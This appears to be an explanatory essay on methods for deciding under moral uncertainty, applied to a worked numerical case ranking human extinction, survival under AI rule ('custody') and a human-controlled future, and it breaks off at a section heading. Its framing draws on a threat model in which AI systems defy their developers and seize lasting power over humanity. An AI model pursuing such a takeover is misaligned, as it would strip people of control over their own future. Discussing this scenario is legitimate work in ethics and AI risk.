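# Custody or Extinction: How Methods for Moral Uncertainty Rank Human Survival Under AI Control

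## Three outcomes, the theories that rank them, and a worked case

Moral uncertainty is doubt about which moral theory is true. An official might know everything that would follow from a policy and still be unsure whether the result would be good. Philosophers have proposed several methods for deciding under this kind of uncertainty: act on the theory that seems most likely, average over the theories weighted by their likelihood, give each theory an equal say, or treat the theories as parties to a negotiation. The choice of method matters most when theories differ widely over what is at stake, as they do over the survival of humanity.

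Artificial intelligence raises that question in an unusual form. Some researchers fear that AI systems much more capable than people will come to pursue goals nobody intended, seize power and keep it. Such a takeover might kill everyone, or it might leave people alive, even comfortable, but with no say over what happens to their species. Anyone making policy about this danger has to judge how much better that kind of survival is than extinction, and how both compare with avoiding a takeover.

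If lives under AI rule would be good, a theory that counts everyone who will ever live and a theory that counts only people alive today both rank survival under AI rule above extinction. They differ over how its value compares with that of a long future under human control. Survival under AI rule has a small fraction of that value if everyone counts, and most of it if only present people do. The two theories rank survival and extinction differently only if later generations under AI rule would fare badly, because only the first theory counts those generations' misery.

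### Custody, extinction and flourishing

In custody, humans survive an AI takeover but have no control over their collective future. In extinction, every human dies in the takeover. In flourishing, no takeover happens and humanity has a long future under its own control.

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, defines takeover in a way that fits this scheme well. In a takeover, AI systems that flagrantly defy their developers' intentions, and that no group of people controls, end up with effectively all power, and they get it by means other than making deals with humans and keeping them. The notes define extinction as every human being dead within 300 years of the takeover and because of it. The worked case below simplifies this by assuming that everyone dies at once.

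Scholars have no settled name for custody. Bales (2024), in *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, distinguishes several aspects of humans losing power to AI. Domination, as Bales uses the word, is illegitimate power over what people do. Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build a good life, with food and shelter, friends and some sense of purpose. Disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Custody is disenfranchisement in which humans survive. The survival condition is needed because extinction would plausibly disenfranchise humanity too. This definition leaves open whether the survivors are also incapacitated, which accounts for most of the difference between a good custody and a bad one.

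Writers on AI risk have described this outcome in ways that can sound contradictory. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts the permanent and unintended disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list permanent disempowerment separately from extinction and allow that people could survive it and be materially prosperous. They add that it could also happen gradually, as people delegate more and more to machines, though custody in the worked case comes only from a takeover. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) draws on Bales for the point that many kinds of disempowerment might fall well short of existential catastrophe. Much depends on which kind of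 disempowerment a writer has in mind and on the standard of comparison, since custody can be a disaster compared with flourishing and still be much better than extinction.

A takeover may also put more than human lives at stake. Carlsmith thinks that sophisticated AI systems may be moral patients, beings whose welfare matters for its own sake. Someone who expected the ruling systems to be conscious and content would see less loss in human disempowerment, though Carlsmith thinks humanity should share power with such minds only by a deliberate and informed choice. For a theory that adds up all well-being, the welfare of AI minds could outweigh everything else. The worked case therefore assumes that the same number of AI minds exist, and fare equally well, in custody and extinction, so their welfare doesn't affect how the two compare. To compare either outcome with flourishing, the case also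 makes a stronger and more doubtful assumption, that AI minds do no better after a takeover than without one.

The decision-maker is a person or body that sets policy on AI, such as a legislature, a regulator, the board of an AI company or a foundation that funds research, and never the AI itself. Decision-makers can rarely pick an outcome, but they can make a takeover less likely or try to make one more survivable. Money or political effort spent on one is not available for the other.

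### Four ways of counting people

An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes as better or worse and may also measure by how much. It leaves room for further rules about what one may do to bring about better outcomes. Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, compare axiologies by their value functions, formulas that assign each population a number. Let n(X) be the number of people in a population X, past, present and future, and let w(X) be their average lifetime well-being.

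On the total view, the value of an outcome is the sum of the well-being of everyone who ever lives:

V(X) = w(X) × n(X)

On the total view, a good life adds the same amount whether it is under way now or begins in fifty thousand years. The best-known problem with this view is that it can rank a huge population with lives barely worth living above a smaller, thriving one. Ten billion people at a well-being of 100 have a total well-being of one trillion, while two trillion people at a well-being of 1 have a total of two trillion. The philosopher Derek Parfit drew attention to this result and named it the Repugnant Conclusion.

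Presentism avoids it by counting only people alive at the time of the choice:

V(X) = w(P) × n(P), where P is everyone in X who exists now

Greaves and Ord let past people count as well, but no present choice alters how their lives went in the cases below, so they drop out of every comparison. A close relative, necessitarianism, counts the people who will exist whatever the chooser does:

V(X) = w(N) × n(N), where N is everyone in X who exists in all the alternatives

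If a child will be born next spring whichever policy a government chooses, that child matters morally according to necessitarianism but not presentism. But if immediate extinction is a possible outcome, no one still unborn is certain to exist, so the same people matter on both views. Presentism can therefore stand in for both in the worked case.

Philosophers call both views person-affecting. They are meant to capture Jan Narveson's idea that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Bostrom (2026) applies this approach to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which asks when it would be best to launch a superintelligent AI if only the interests of existing people count. In the simplest version of the model, people now have 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence cured ageing and held death rates at those of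 a healthy twenty-year-old. An immediate launch with a probability x of killing everyone raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which holds for any x below about 97%. Bostrom presents the person-affecting perspective as one among several and leaves the impersonal perspective, which includes possible future generations, for later work. On the total view, most of the loss from extinction would be the loss of those generations.

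Critical-level views start from the total view and raise the bar. An added life improves an outcome only if its well-being is above a set level, α:

V(X) = (w(X) − α) × n(X)

With α at zero, this is the total view. With α above zero, adding a life barely worth living makes the outcome worse, so no number of such lives can outweigh a thriving population. This creates a different problem. Suppose a good life scores 1 and α is 0.6. Adding ten people at 0.5, all with lives worth living, changes the total by 10 × (0.5 − 0.6), or −1. Adding one person at −0.1, whose life is worse than no life at all, changes it by −0.7. The critical-level view therefore ranks adding the one person above adding the ten. Population ethicists call this the Sadistic Conclusion, and they are still looking for a way to avoid both it and the Repugnant Conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*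 (2025) describes a sufficiently high critical level as a double-edged sword.

Greaves and Ord support trying to work out which axiology is true, but they point out that progress will be slow and that some decisions cannot wait. Impossibility theorems show that any axiology that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion must accept some other implication that most people find hard to believe, such as a circular ranking or the preference for bad lives over good ones just described. They conclude that any honest inquirer must be uncertain. Such a person divides their credence among several axiologies, giving each some probability of being true.

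All four value functions measure only well-being, so the loss of self-government in custody lowers an outcome's value only to the extent that it makes people's lives worse. Someone who thinks a species ought to govern itself, regardless of the effect on well-being, would assign custody a lower value than any of the figures below.

### The worked case

The numbers in this case are illustrative. They keep the arithmetic short, and no cited author proposed them or made the calculations that follow.

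One unit is the remaining well-being of the eight billion people now alive if their future goes well. Each later generation of that size with good lives also counts as one unit, which is a simplification because people now alive have already lived part of their lives. Flourishing contains 10,000 such generations, including the present one, so its value is 10,000 units on the total view and 1 on presentism.

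The length of that future comes from a calculation by Greaves and Ord, who suppose that humanity has an expected one million years left, with seven billion new people each century, each living 100 years. That makes 10,000 populations. They consider a million years, if anything, very conservative. An average mammalian species lasts one to two million years, and the Sun will take more than a billion years to dry out the Earth.

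Extinction counts as 0 on both theories because the tally begins at the takeover and leaves out the suffering of the dying. Everything before the takeover is the same in all the outcomes.

In custody the people now alive get 0.8 of a unit between them. That could mean that everyone is a fifth worse off, or that a fifth of people die in the takeover and the rest live as well as before; a sum of well-being is the same either way. Custody also lasts 10,000 generations, but each later one has only 1% of today's numbers, or 80 million people. If their lives were fully good, such a generation would count for 0.01 of a unit. In good custody the later lives are half as good as that, at +0.5. In bad custody they are at −0.5, worse than not living. The total view then gives, after rounding:

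Good custody: 0.8 + (9,999 × 0.01 × 0.5) = 50.8

Bad custody: 0.8 − (9,999 × 0.01 × 0.5) = −49.2

| Outcome | Total view | Presentism |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0 | 0 |
| Good custody | 50.8 | 0.8 |
| Bad custody | −49.2 | 0.8 |
| Flourishing | 10,000 | 1 |

One of the case's two questions, the outright choice, is whether custody or extinction ranks higher. With good custody, presentism and the total view both rank flourishing highest, then custody, then extinction. They disagree about how far apart the outcomes are. On presentism, custody is 80% of the way from extinction to flourishing. On the total view, it is about 0.5% of the way, because 99% of the later people never exist and the rest live half as well as they could.

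The theories disagree about whether bad custody is better than extinction. Presentism still puts custody ahead by 0.8 units, since it does not count later generations, who are not yet alive at the time of the choice. The total view puts extinction ahead by 49.2 units. The present generation has very little well-being at stake compared with the very many later lives, so the total view's ranking depends almost entirely on whether those lives are good or bad. The break-even point is an average well-being of about −0.008. It is also fair to object to presentism that some 800 billion people would live in misery under bad custody, yet on that theory their lives make no difference to whether it is worth choosing.

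A critical-level view can reverse the order on which the total view and presentism agree, even when custody is good. People now alive exist in both outcomes, so the critical level, α, cancels out for them, but it is subtracted from the score of every later life. Custody's score minus extinction's is then 0.8 + 99.99 × (0.5 − α), which is negative once α passes about 0.508. At α = 0.6, good custody ranks roughly nine units below extinction, although everyone in it has a life worth living. Flourishing would still score about 4,000 units above extinction on the same view.

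The policy choice is closer to what a regulator or a foundation faces. It assumes that custody is good and that takeovers at present split evenly between custody and extinction, though Redwood Research guesses that only about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction. The first option, prevention, cuts the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. The second, survival, leaves that chance unchanged but shifts ten percentage points of probability from extinction to custody. The third, a mixed option, achieves 80% of each effect. The overall chance of a takeover can be anything from 20% up, because a lower chance, split evenly, would leave less than ten points of extinction to shift.

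A takeover is worth the average of custody and extinction, which is 25.4 on the total view and 0.4 on presentism. The gain from prevention is one hundredth of the distance from there to flourishing:

Total view: 0.01 × (10,000 − 25.4) = 99.75

Presentism: 0.01 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.006

The gain from survival is a tenth of the distance from extinction to custody:

Total view: 0.10 × (50.8 − 0) = 5.08

Presentism: 0.10 × (0.8 − 0) = 0.08

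The mixed option gains 80% of each sum, which is 0.8 × (99.75 + 5.08) on the total view and 0.8 × (0.006 + 0.08) on presentism.

| Option | Gain on the total view | Gain on presentism |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 99.75 | 0.006 |
| Survival | 5.08 | 0.08 |
| Mixed | 83.86 | 0.069 |

The two theories rank the outcomes in the same order, but they rank the options differently because they assign different gaps in value between the outcomes. The total view puts prevention first, the mixed option second and survival last, and presentism reverses that order. On the total view, turning certain extinction into certain custody would be worth 50.8, about as much as cutting the chance of a takeover by half a percentage point. On presentism, prevention would have to cut that chance by more than 13 percentage points to rank above survival.

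Every option is still a gain on both theories. If custody were bad, survival would score −4.92 on the total view, and the theories would disagree about whether to attempt it at all. With good custody, neither theory ranks the mixed option first, but it keeps 84% of the best available gain on the total view and 86% on presentism, so a method that looks for compromise could favour it. A method that adds the theories' scores together also needs to settle whether a unit on one theory should weigh the same as a unit on the other. The table does not settle this, even though both columns use the well-being of people now alive as their unit.

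## Following the likeliest theory or counting votes, 1996 to 2016

My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and the Borda rule require knowing only which theory seems likelier and how each theory ranks the options. They don't require comparing a unit of value on the total view with a unit on presentism, so they appeal to people who doubt that moral theories share a common scale. The papers proposing these methods did not apply them to AI takeover. The verdicts on custody, extinction and the three policies below are new calculations from the illustrative worked case.

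### How the rules work

In 1996 Edward Gracely argued that a person unsure which ethical theory is right should find "the one most likely to be right" and act on it. Philosophers now call this rule My Favourite Theory. MacAskill and Ord (2018) quote the passage in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* in order to reject the rule. Many people already do something close to what it recommends. Gustafsson (2022) observes in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that they call themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and try to live accordingly.

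Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a refined version in 2014. If two theories tie for the highest credence, a person who has just violated one must keep following the other rather than switch between them. If the favourite theory permits every option, the person follows the next most credible theory.

My Favourite Option selects the option most likely to be right. An option's score is the combined credence of the theories that rank it first, so several less likely theories that agree can outweigh the most likely one.

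The Borda rule, which William MacAskill adapted from voting theory in 2016, also uses the lower places in each ranking. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, he describes the simplest way of scoring, in which an option gets one point from each theory for every option the theory ranks below it. The decision-maker multiplies each theory's points by their credence in that theory and adds up the results. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) also subtracts a point for every option ranked above, which leaves the final order unchanged if no theory ranks two options equally.

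The argument for the Borda rule starts from a judge who is confident that a defendant is innocent but knows that a crowd will riot, and people will die, if she acquits him. She can convict, call a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a theory that ranks the options in that order, 34% in one that ranks the retrial first and conviction last, and 31% in one that ranks acquittal first and conviction last. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select conviction. Yet she is certain that a retrial is at least second best, and it is almost as likely as conviction to be the right choice. A simple Borda count gives the retrial 1.34, acquittal 0.96 and conviction 0.70.

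Many voting theorists would instead compare options head to head and choose any option that beats each of the others. MacAskill and colleagues reject such methods because greater credence in a theory can switch the choice to an option that theory ranks lower. In one of their cases, a military commander divides her credence among five moral views. When her credence in one view rises from 1/16 to 1/4, a simple head-to-head method switches to an option that view ranks below the original choice. The Borda rule can't have this problem, because extra credence in a theory only helps the options it ranks higher.

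### Verdicts on the worked case

In an outright choice between good custody and extinction, both the total view and presentism rank custody higher, so all three rules select it whatever the credences. If custody is bad, the total view favors extinction and presentism favors custody, and each rule follows whichever theory has more than half the credence. The rules therefore select extinction at 51% credence in the total view and custody at 49%.

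The policy choice has three options, so the Borda rule can take into account more of each theory's ranking than its top choice. Let q be the credence in the total view, with the rest in presentism.

| Option | Points on the total view | Points on presentism | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | 2 | 0 | 2q |
| Mixed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Survival | 0 | 2 | 2(1 − q) |

Prevention wins if q is above one half, and survival wins if it is below. At exactly one half, all three options score 1, so the mixed option can tie but never win outright. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option also switch from survival to prevention when q rises above one half, and neither selects the mixed option, because no theory ranks it first.

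This result is disappointing for a rule that handled the retrial so well. The mixed option keeps about 85% of the best available gain on both theories, but the Borda rule counts only its second-place rank and so scores it halfway between best and worst. The retrial also had the advantage that one theory ranked it first.

A third theory that counted only the first ten generations could do the same for the mixed option. On the worked case's figures, prevention would gain 0.096 units, survival 0.085 and the mixed option 0.144. With 40% credence in the total view, 45% in presentism and 15% in this ten-generation view, the mixed option has the highest Borda score at 1.15, compared with 0.95 for prevention and 0.90 for survival. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option would still select survival.

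The Borda rule's result can depend on which options are listed, an objection that MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge. With only the total view and presentism in play, and 55% credence in the total view, prevention beats survival by 1.10 to 0.90. Suppose someone then proposes a second survival programme that achieves 95% of what the first does and is worse than it on both theories. Adding this programme gives the original survival programme an extra point on each theory, but gives prevention an extra point only on the total view, because presentism ranks the new programme above both prevention and the mixed option. Survival now wins by 1.90 to 1.65. An official who drafted the options could therefore change the outcome by adding an inferior one.

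### How many theories are there?

My Favourite Theory has a similar problem, because its choice can depend on how the list divides up theories. Suppose a regulator has 40% credence in the total view, 35% in presentism and 25% in necessitarianism. My Favourite Theory selects prevention because the total view has the highest credence. My Favourite Option selects survival, which is 60% likely to be right because both person-affecting views rank it first. The Borda rule also selects survival, with 1.2 points, compared with 1 for the mixed option and 0.8 for prevention.

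But the regulator might regard presentism and necessitarianism as two versions of one person-affecting theory. That theory would have 60% credence, so My Favourite Theory would now select survival, even though the regulator's opinion of each view has not changed. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule give the same answer either way, because merging two theories with identical rankings does not change either rule's sums.

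Applying My Favourite Theory, then, requires a principle for telling theories apart. Gustafsson and Torpman proposed that two theories are versions of the same one only if the decision-maker is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. Presentism and necessitarianism agree about the three policies but not about children who will be born whatever a government does. A legislature will surely make decisions about such children, so it must treat the two views as separate theories and choose prevention. A foundation certain that it would only fund work on extinction could treat them as one and choose survival. It's hard to see why a decision about AI should depend on whether the same body will also vote on child health.

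MacAskill and Ord give a more extreme example. Tracy has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. She doesn't know how much extra weight to give, so she has 1% credence in each of 98 versions that differ in a few rare cases. According to every version, the option that utilitarianism recommends is wrong. Under Gustafsson and Torpman's principle, utilitarianism is still her favourite theory, so she must do what she is 98% sure is wrong.

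Critical-level views can be split just as easily. A person might be 98% confident that the critical level is above 0.51, divide that confidence equally among 98 possible levels, and give the total view the other 2%. My Favourite Theory would then rank good custody above extinction, because the total view would be the likeliest single theory.

Gustafsson thinks the objection fails. If it assumes that people should do what is probably right, it relies on My Favourite Option, which has a serious flaw. If it assumes that the 98 versions belong together, there must be a good reason to group them, and My Favourite Theory can use that reason as its principle for grouping. He adds that a theory may deserve less credence if it contains an arbitrary number. The reply is fair but incomplete, because he doesn't supply the better principle, and the regulator can't choose between prevention and survival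 without it.

My Favourite Option is flawed because it can lead a person in a circle. MacAskill and Ord describe Ursula, who divides her credence almost equally among three theories and starts with option A. Two of the theories rank B above A, so she swaps. A different pair ranks C above B, so she swaps again. The remaining pair ranks A′ above C, so she ends up with A′, which all three theories rank below A. Prevention, survival and the mixed option can't form such a circle as long as no theory ranks the mixed option last. But a public body that revises its plans over decades may face other choices that do form one.

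### Stakes, and Gustafsson's change of mind

A more familiar complaint is that all three rules ignore how much is at stake. MacAskill and Ord imagine two theories with credences of 51% and 49%. On the likelier theory, option A is right and option B is slightly wrong. On the other, A is gravely wrong and B is right. My Favourite Theory and My Favourite Option both select A, as does the Borda rule when there are only two options, even though A has a 49% chance of being gravely wrong and B has a 51% chance of being only slightly wrong.

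The worked case contains a much larger gap. On presentism, survival is better than prevention by 0.074 units. On the total view, prevention is better than survival by 94.67 units, almost 1,300 times as much if a unit weighs the same on both theories. Yet at 51% credence in presentism, a lead of only 2 points, all three rules select survival. They would do so even if flourishing lasted a million times longer.

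Defenders reply that the theories share no common scale, so nobody can say that one has more at stake than another. Gracely considered the attempt to weigh one theory's concerns against another's "ultimately meaningless and fruitless". The reply is strong when a utilitarian and a believer in absolute rights disagree about killing one person to save fifty. It is weaker for the total view and presentism, because both count the well-being of people now alive, which is an obvious candidate for a shared unit. MacAskill and Ord apply their objection only where theories can be compared.

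Gustafsson has since turned against My Favourite Theory, and his new argument does not require comparing the theories' values on a common scale. Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories and is about to read a paper that will raise their credence in one of them to 60%. If the paper supports the first theory, they will choose between a risky option, worth 5 on that theory and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. If it supports the second theory, they will face the same choice with the theories' values swapped. My Favourite Theory selects the risky option in either case, because that option is better according to whichever theory they then find more likely.

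Suppose the first theory is true. There is a 60% chance that the paper will support it, so always gambling has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1, or 3.4. Always playing safe is worth 4. The values are the same if the second theory is true. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory can therefore know in advance that their plan is worse than another available plan, whichever theory is true. My Favourite Option and the Borda rule require the same plan and have the same defect.

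The values on offer in this example depend on what the paper says, which may look suspicious. Gustafsson builds a longer case without that feature, in which the same shift in credence leaves the required plan worth 5.3 on each theory and an alternative worth 6. A person could choose the better plan at the start and stick to it, but only by disregarding the moral evidence that arrived later, and he sees no reason to privilege the moment when they made the plan. For an institution that expects its moral views to shift over the years, this is a more practical worry than the single-paper example suggests.

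Gustafsson therefore moves back towards averaging value across theories, the method that My Favourite Theory was meant to replace. Averaging avoids the defect as long as the decision-maker keeps to one exchange rate between theories, even an arbitrary one, and he thinks it may be the best method available. He also leaves open the possibility that a rational person must be certain of a single moral theory, though he grants that this is not very helpful to people who are uncertain.

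## Maximising expected choiceworthiness and the pull of the total view, 2000 to 2018

Averaging value across theories, the method to which Gustafsson has returned, weights each theory by how likely it is and by how much is at stake on it. Philosophers call the rule maximising expected choiceworthiness. Choiceworthiness is a number for how strongly a theory favours an option, and an option's expected choiceworthiness is the average of those numbers, weighted by credence:

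EC(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + … + C(Tₙ) × CWₙ(A)

Here C(T₁) is the decision-maker's credence in the first theory, and CW₁(A) is the choiceworthiness of option A on that theory. The decision-maker chooses the option with the highest total. Ted Lockhart defended a version of this rule in a 2000 book. By the time MacAskill and Ord made their case for it in 2018, philosophers often treated it as the default, but few had argued for it.

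The rule requires two kinds of information that the Borda rule does not. The first is the relative size of the gaps between options under each theory. On the total view, for instance, prevention's lead over the mixed option is about a fifth of the mixed option's lead over survival. The second is a rate for converting one theory's units into another's. MacAskill and Ord recommend the rule only for theories that meet both requirements.

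### The argument from ordinary risk

The standard way to handle doubt about facts is to average over the possible outcomes. Greaves and Ord give the example of locking a bicycle outside an office. The chance of theft on any given day is probably below 5%, but people lock the bicycle anyway because turning a key is much less trouble than losing it. MacAskill and Ord argue that doubt about morality should be handled the same way. Nobody thinks that uncertainty about biology and uncertainty about arithmetic need different decision rules, so an exception for ethics would be arbitrary.

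MacAskill and Ord defend assigning probabilities to moral theories against the objection that this makes no sense because moral truths hold necessarily. They reply that mathematical truths are necessary too. Suppose someone offers a bet that pays $10 if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. The digit could not have been different, but a person who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to $1, since there are ten possible digits and she has no reason to favour any of them.

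MacAskill and Ord also describe a diner who is certain that eating a person is wrong but unsure whether a chicken is a person in the relevant sense. She can't tell whether her doubt is factual, about what chickens experience, or moral, about what makes something a person. If the two kinds of doubt called for different rules, she might have to work hard to find out which kind she had before she could order. They reasonably call this bizarre.

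The argument supports plain averaging only if that is the right response to ordinary risk. MacAskill and Ord are open to Lara Buchak's alternative, which allows a cautious person to give extra weight to the worse outcomes, as long as the same rule applies to moral uncertainty. The analogy is also incomplete because it doesn't supply a common scale for different moral views. Someone deciding whether to lock a bicycle can use her own preferences to compare the effort with the possible loss. There is no equally obvious way to compare the total view's stakes with presentism's, and they can't be averaged without one.

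### A rate of exchange between theories

Greaves and Ord describe a natural way to set the rate. The total view and presentism agree that well-being is what is valuable and disagree only about whose well-being counts, so one can assume that a benefit to a person alive today has the same value on both. Giving that benefit to ten future people is then worth ten times as much on the total view and nothing on presentism. This comparison is content-based because it depends on what the theories are about. The verdicts below are based on it, so a unit in the worked case has the same weight on both theories.

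Sceptics deny that any such rate exists. Gracely argues in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories* (1996) that ethical frameworks are fundamentally different views of the moral world. John Broome argues in *Climate Matters* (2012) that comparisons across theories are almost always impossible. His example is the total view and the average view, on which an outcome's value is the average well-being of everyone who ever lives.

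Greaves and Ord show the difficulty with two small populations. One has 4 people at a well-being of 50, for a total of 200, and the other has 16 people at 25, for a total of 400. Someone with equal credence in the average and total views might calculate that the larger population is better by ½ × (25 − 50) + ½ × (400 − 200), or 87.5. But the average view fixes only the ratios between value gaps. Values of 25 million and 50 million represent it equally well, and with those values the smaller population is better. The decision-maker can therefore get either answer unless something fixes the scale.

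MacAskill and colleagues reply that a few pairs of moral theories being hard to compare doesn't show that every pair is. They say the obvious assumption is that saving a human life matters equally under a utilitarianism that counts only humans and one that also counts animals. They say the same of a utilitarianism that counts only people now alive and one that counts everyone, which is almost exactly the comparison required in the worked case. They add that people already compare moral views in ordinary speech, as when someone says that Laura once thought stealing from big companies mildly wrong and now thinks it outrageous.

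They are less satisfied with existing accounts of what makes such comparisons true. One proposal is to find options where two theories agree on the relative sizes of the differences in value, and to treat those differences as equal across the theories. This fails for utilitarianism and prioritarianism. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. If we save two people aged 16 who would each live to 25, the utilitarian counts a gain of 9 for each person and the prioritarian counts a gain of 1 for each. One prioritarian unit would then equal nine utilitarian units. But if the two people are aged 64 and would live to 81, the same reasoning makes one prioritarian unit equal to seventeen utilitarian units.

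The total view and presentism avoid this inconsistency. They agree about every choice that affects only living people, and for the same reason, so any such choice yields the same rate. This agreement doesn't make the rate compulsory. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a woman who has always valued her family's welfare above that of strangers but comes to believe that everyone matters equally. She might decide that her family never deserved the extra weight, or that strangers deserve it too. The two theories rank every option identically, but more is at stake on the second. A presentist could likewise think that living people matter far more than they do on the total view. Greaves and Ord allow that each person might have to settle on a rate but could rationally choose from a wide range. The content-based rate would then be the natural starting point, and a decision-maker who preferred another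 would have to explain why.

*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (Côté 2023) argues more generally that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on reasonable and very minimal definitions of a moral theory. It also argues that any theory of deciding under moral uncertainty must produce pathological results. This second claim would count against the rival rules too, including My Favourite Theory and the Borda rule.

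One could reply to the first claim by narrowing the range of theories. Greaves and Ord consider only axiologies that assign values to outcomes and rank them without gaps or circles. For a few such theories and a fixed rate, the formula is a short sum that always has an answer. But Greaves and Ord think a person should plausibly give some credence to less orderly theories too, and they have "very little idea" how to include them. Côté's result is therefore a reason to treat the verdicts below as conditional on a short list of orderly theories.

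### Why the total view's stake outgrows the others

A theory overpowers its rivals if it decides the choice despite a low credence because the stakes are so much higher on that theory. Greaves and Ord examine whether the total view systematically overpowers presentism, necessitarianism, the average view and two views from the philosopher Thomas Hurka, on which each extra life adds less value than the one before. They find that, for any nonzero credence in the total view, it prevails in three kinds of case once enough people are involved.

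The simplest case is adding one person whose life is good but below average. On the total view, this adds the same value whether ten people already exist or ten billion. On the average view, it is a loss that shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows, and the same is true on Hurka's views. On the two person-affecting views, it is neither a gain nor a loss. In a large enough population, the total view's small fixed gain therefore outweighs the losses on the other views. Greaves and Ord point out that this reverses a common intuition, which Hurka shares, that below-average additions are welcome in a small population and unwelcome in a large one.

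The case closest to AI policy concerns extinction. Suppose an action would certainly make present people a little better off, by b in total, but would add p to the probability that no later generation ever exists. Let W be the total well-being of all those later generations. Refusing the action then has these values:

Total view: p × W − b

Presentism: −b

If humanity's possible future doubles in length, W doubles, and it can grow without limit. The sacrifice b stays the same because it falls only on people alive now. On the average view, extinction changes the average standard of living by no more than the gap between present and future standards, and adding generations at the same standard doesn't widen that gap. On Hurka's views, the value of extra people approaches a ceiling. Any rival view that supports the risky action therefore does so by a limited amount.

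For someone with credence q in the total view and the rest in presentism, the expected value of refusing is q × p × W − b. Refusing is the better option if q is greater than b ÷ (p × W), so doubling the size of the future halves the credence in the total view required to favour refusal.

Greaves and Ord then give a numerical example with a million-year future, the source of the 10,000 generations in the worked case. Refusing the risky action reduces each living person's lifetime well-being by 0.1% and lowers the probability of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000. In units of one generation's well-being, the reduction in risk is worth 10,000 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1, and the sacrifice is 0.001. The total view therefore favours refusing by 0.099, and presentism favours the risky action by 0.001. The first figure is 99 times the second, so a credence of about 1% in the total view is enough for refusing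 to maximise expected choiceworthiness.

The model assumes that the present generation lives out its life before humanity ends. If extinction killed everyone at once, presentism would also count the reduction in risk as a benefit, but only of about 0.00001 units, a hundredth of the sacrifice. The argument depends most on the expected length of the future, which the model sets at a million years. With 100,000 years, the total view would need a credence of 10% to prevail. With 10,000 years, the sacrifice would exactly cancel the benefit even on the total view. Greaves and Ord regard their numbers as reasonable but open to debate.

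Their third case, settling other planets, leaves far more room for error. They suppose that humanity settles 100,000 planets, and that each settlement lasts 200,000 years with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. To make this possible, present people accept a 10% drop in their quality of life for a century. The stakes are then 100 million times as high under the total view as under presentism. Even with only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the ratio would be about 50 to 1.

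Once the total view prevails in any of these cases, it continues to prevail as the numbers grow. To resist it in the extinction case, a theory would have to favour the risky action ever more strongly, without limit, as the threatened future grew larger. Greaves and Ord give the example of a Reverse Total View, which reverses the sign of every value, and call it completely implausible. They doubt that any serious axiology meets this condition, with a partial exception for critical-level views. All these ratios depend on the content-based rate, and Greaves and Ord reach no firm result for rates based on the structure of each theory's values.

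### Verdicts on the worked case

Greaves and Ord did not consider AI takeover, so the following figures are new calculations from the illustrative case. In a choice between good custody and extinction, averaging gives the same ranking as the earlier rules. Both theories favour custody, so it ranks first however credence is divided between them.

In the policy choice, the winning option depends on very small differences in credence:

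| Credence in the total view | Prevention | Mixed | Survival | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.016 | 0.077 | 0.081 | Survival |
| 0.1% | 0.106 | 0.153 | 0.085 | Mixed |
| 1% | 1.003 | 0.907 | 0.130 | Prevention |

Maximising expected choiceworthiness ranks survival first if credence in the total view is below about 0.014%, the mixed option first from there to about 0.39%, and prevention first above that. My Favourite Theory and the Borda rule both switch from survival to prevention at 50%, a threshold more than a hundred times higher. With only these two theories, neither rule can choose the mixed option outright, whereas maximising expected choiceworthiness can, though only for someone more than 99.6% sure of presentism. Greaves and Ord think that an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the total view and its critical-level relatives, however much the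 inquirer dislikes the Repugnant Conclusion. A 1% credence in the total view itself is enough for prevention.

The thresholds are so low because flourishing lasts so long. If flourishing and custody both lasted 100 generations, or about 10,000 years, the mixed option would win at credences in the total view between 1.4% and 40%, and a person's credence could easily fall in that range. A different exchange rate between the theories could also make the mixed option win. At equal credence in the two theories, a unit on presentism would have to count for about 250 units on the total view before the mixed option overtook prevention, and for about 7,000 before survival overtook the mixed option. A presentist might well think that living people deserve some extra weight, but 250 times is a lot.

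Maximising expected choiceworthiness ranks extinction above bad custody once credence in the total view passes 1.6%, because the total view counts the unhappy lives of later generations. A regulator who was 98% sure that only people now alive matter, and gave the total view the other 2%, would have to conclude that it was better for all eight billion of them to die than to live on under AI rule. Whether this result is fanatical is a separate dispute. The people now alive are worth 0.8 units on both theories and each later generation is worth −0.005 on the total view, so the threshold credence is 160 divided by the number of later generations, or 1.6% for 10,000 generations. With fewer than 160 generations, custody ranks higher even for someone certain of the total view. With 100,000, extinction ranks higher once credence in the total view passes 0.16%.

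Nobody would know in advance whether custody would be good or bad, but the same averaging can account for that uncertainty. Someone certain of the total view should prefer extinction if the probability of bad custody is above 50.8%. For someone with just 10% credence in the total view, the threshold rises only to 58%. So unless credence in the total view is very small, the outright choice depends almost entirely on the factual question of whether the later generations would have lives worth living.

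### When several critical levels are in play

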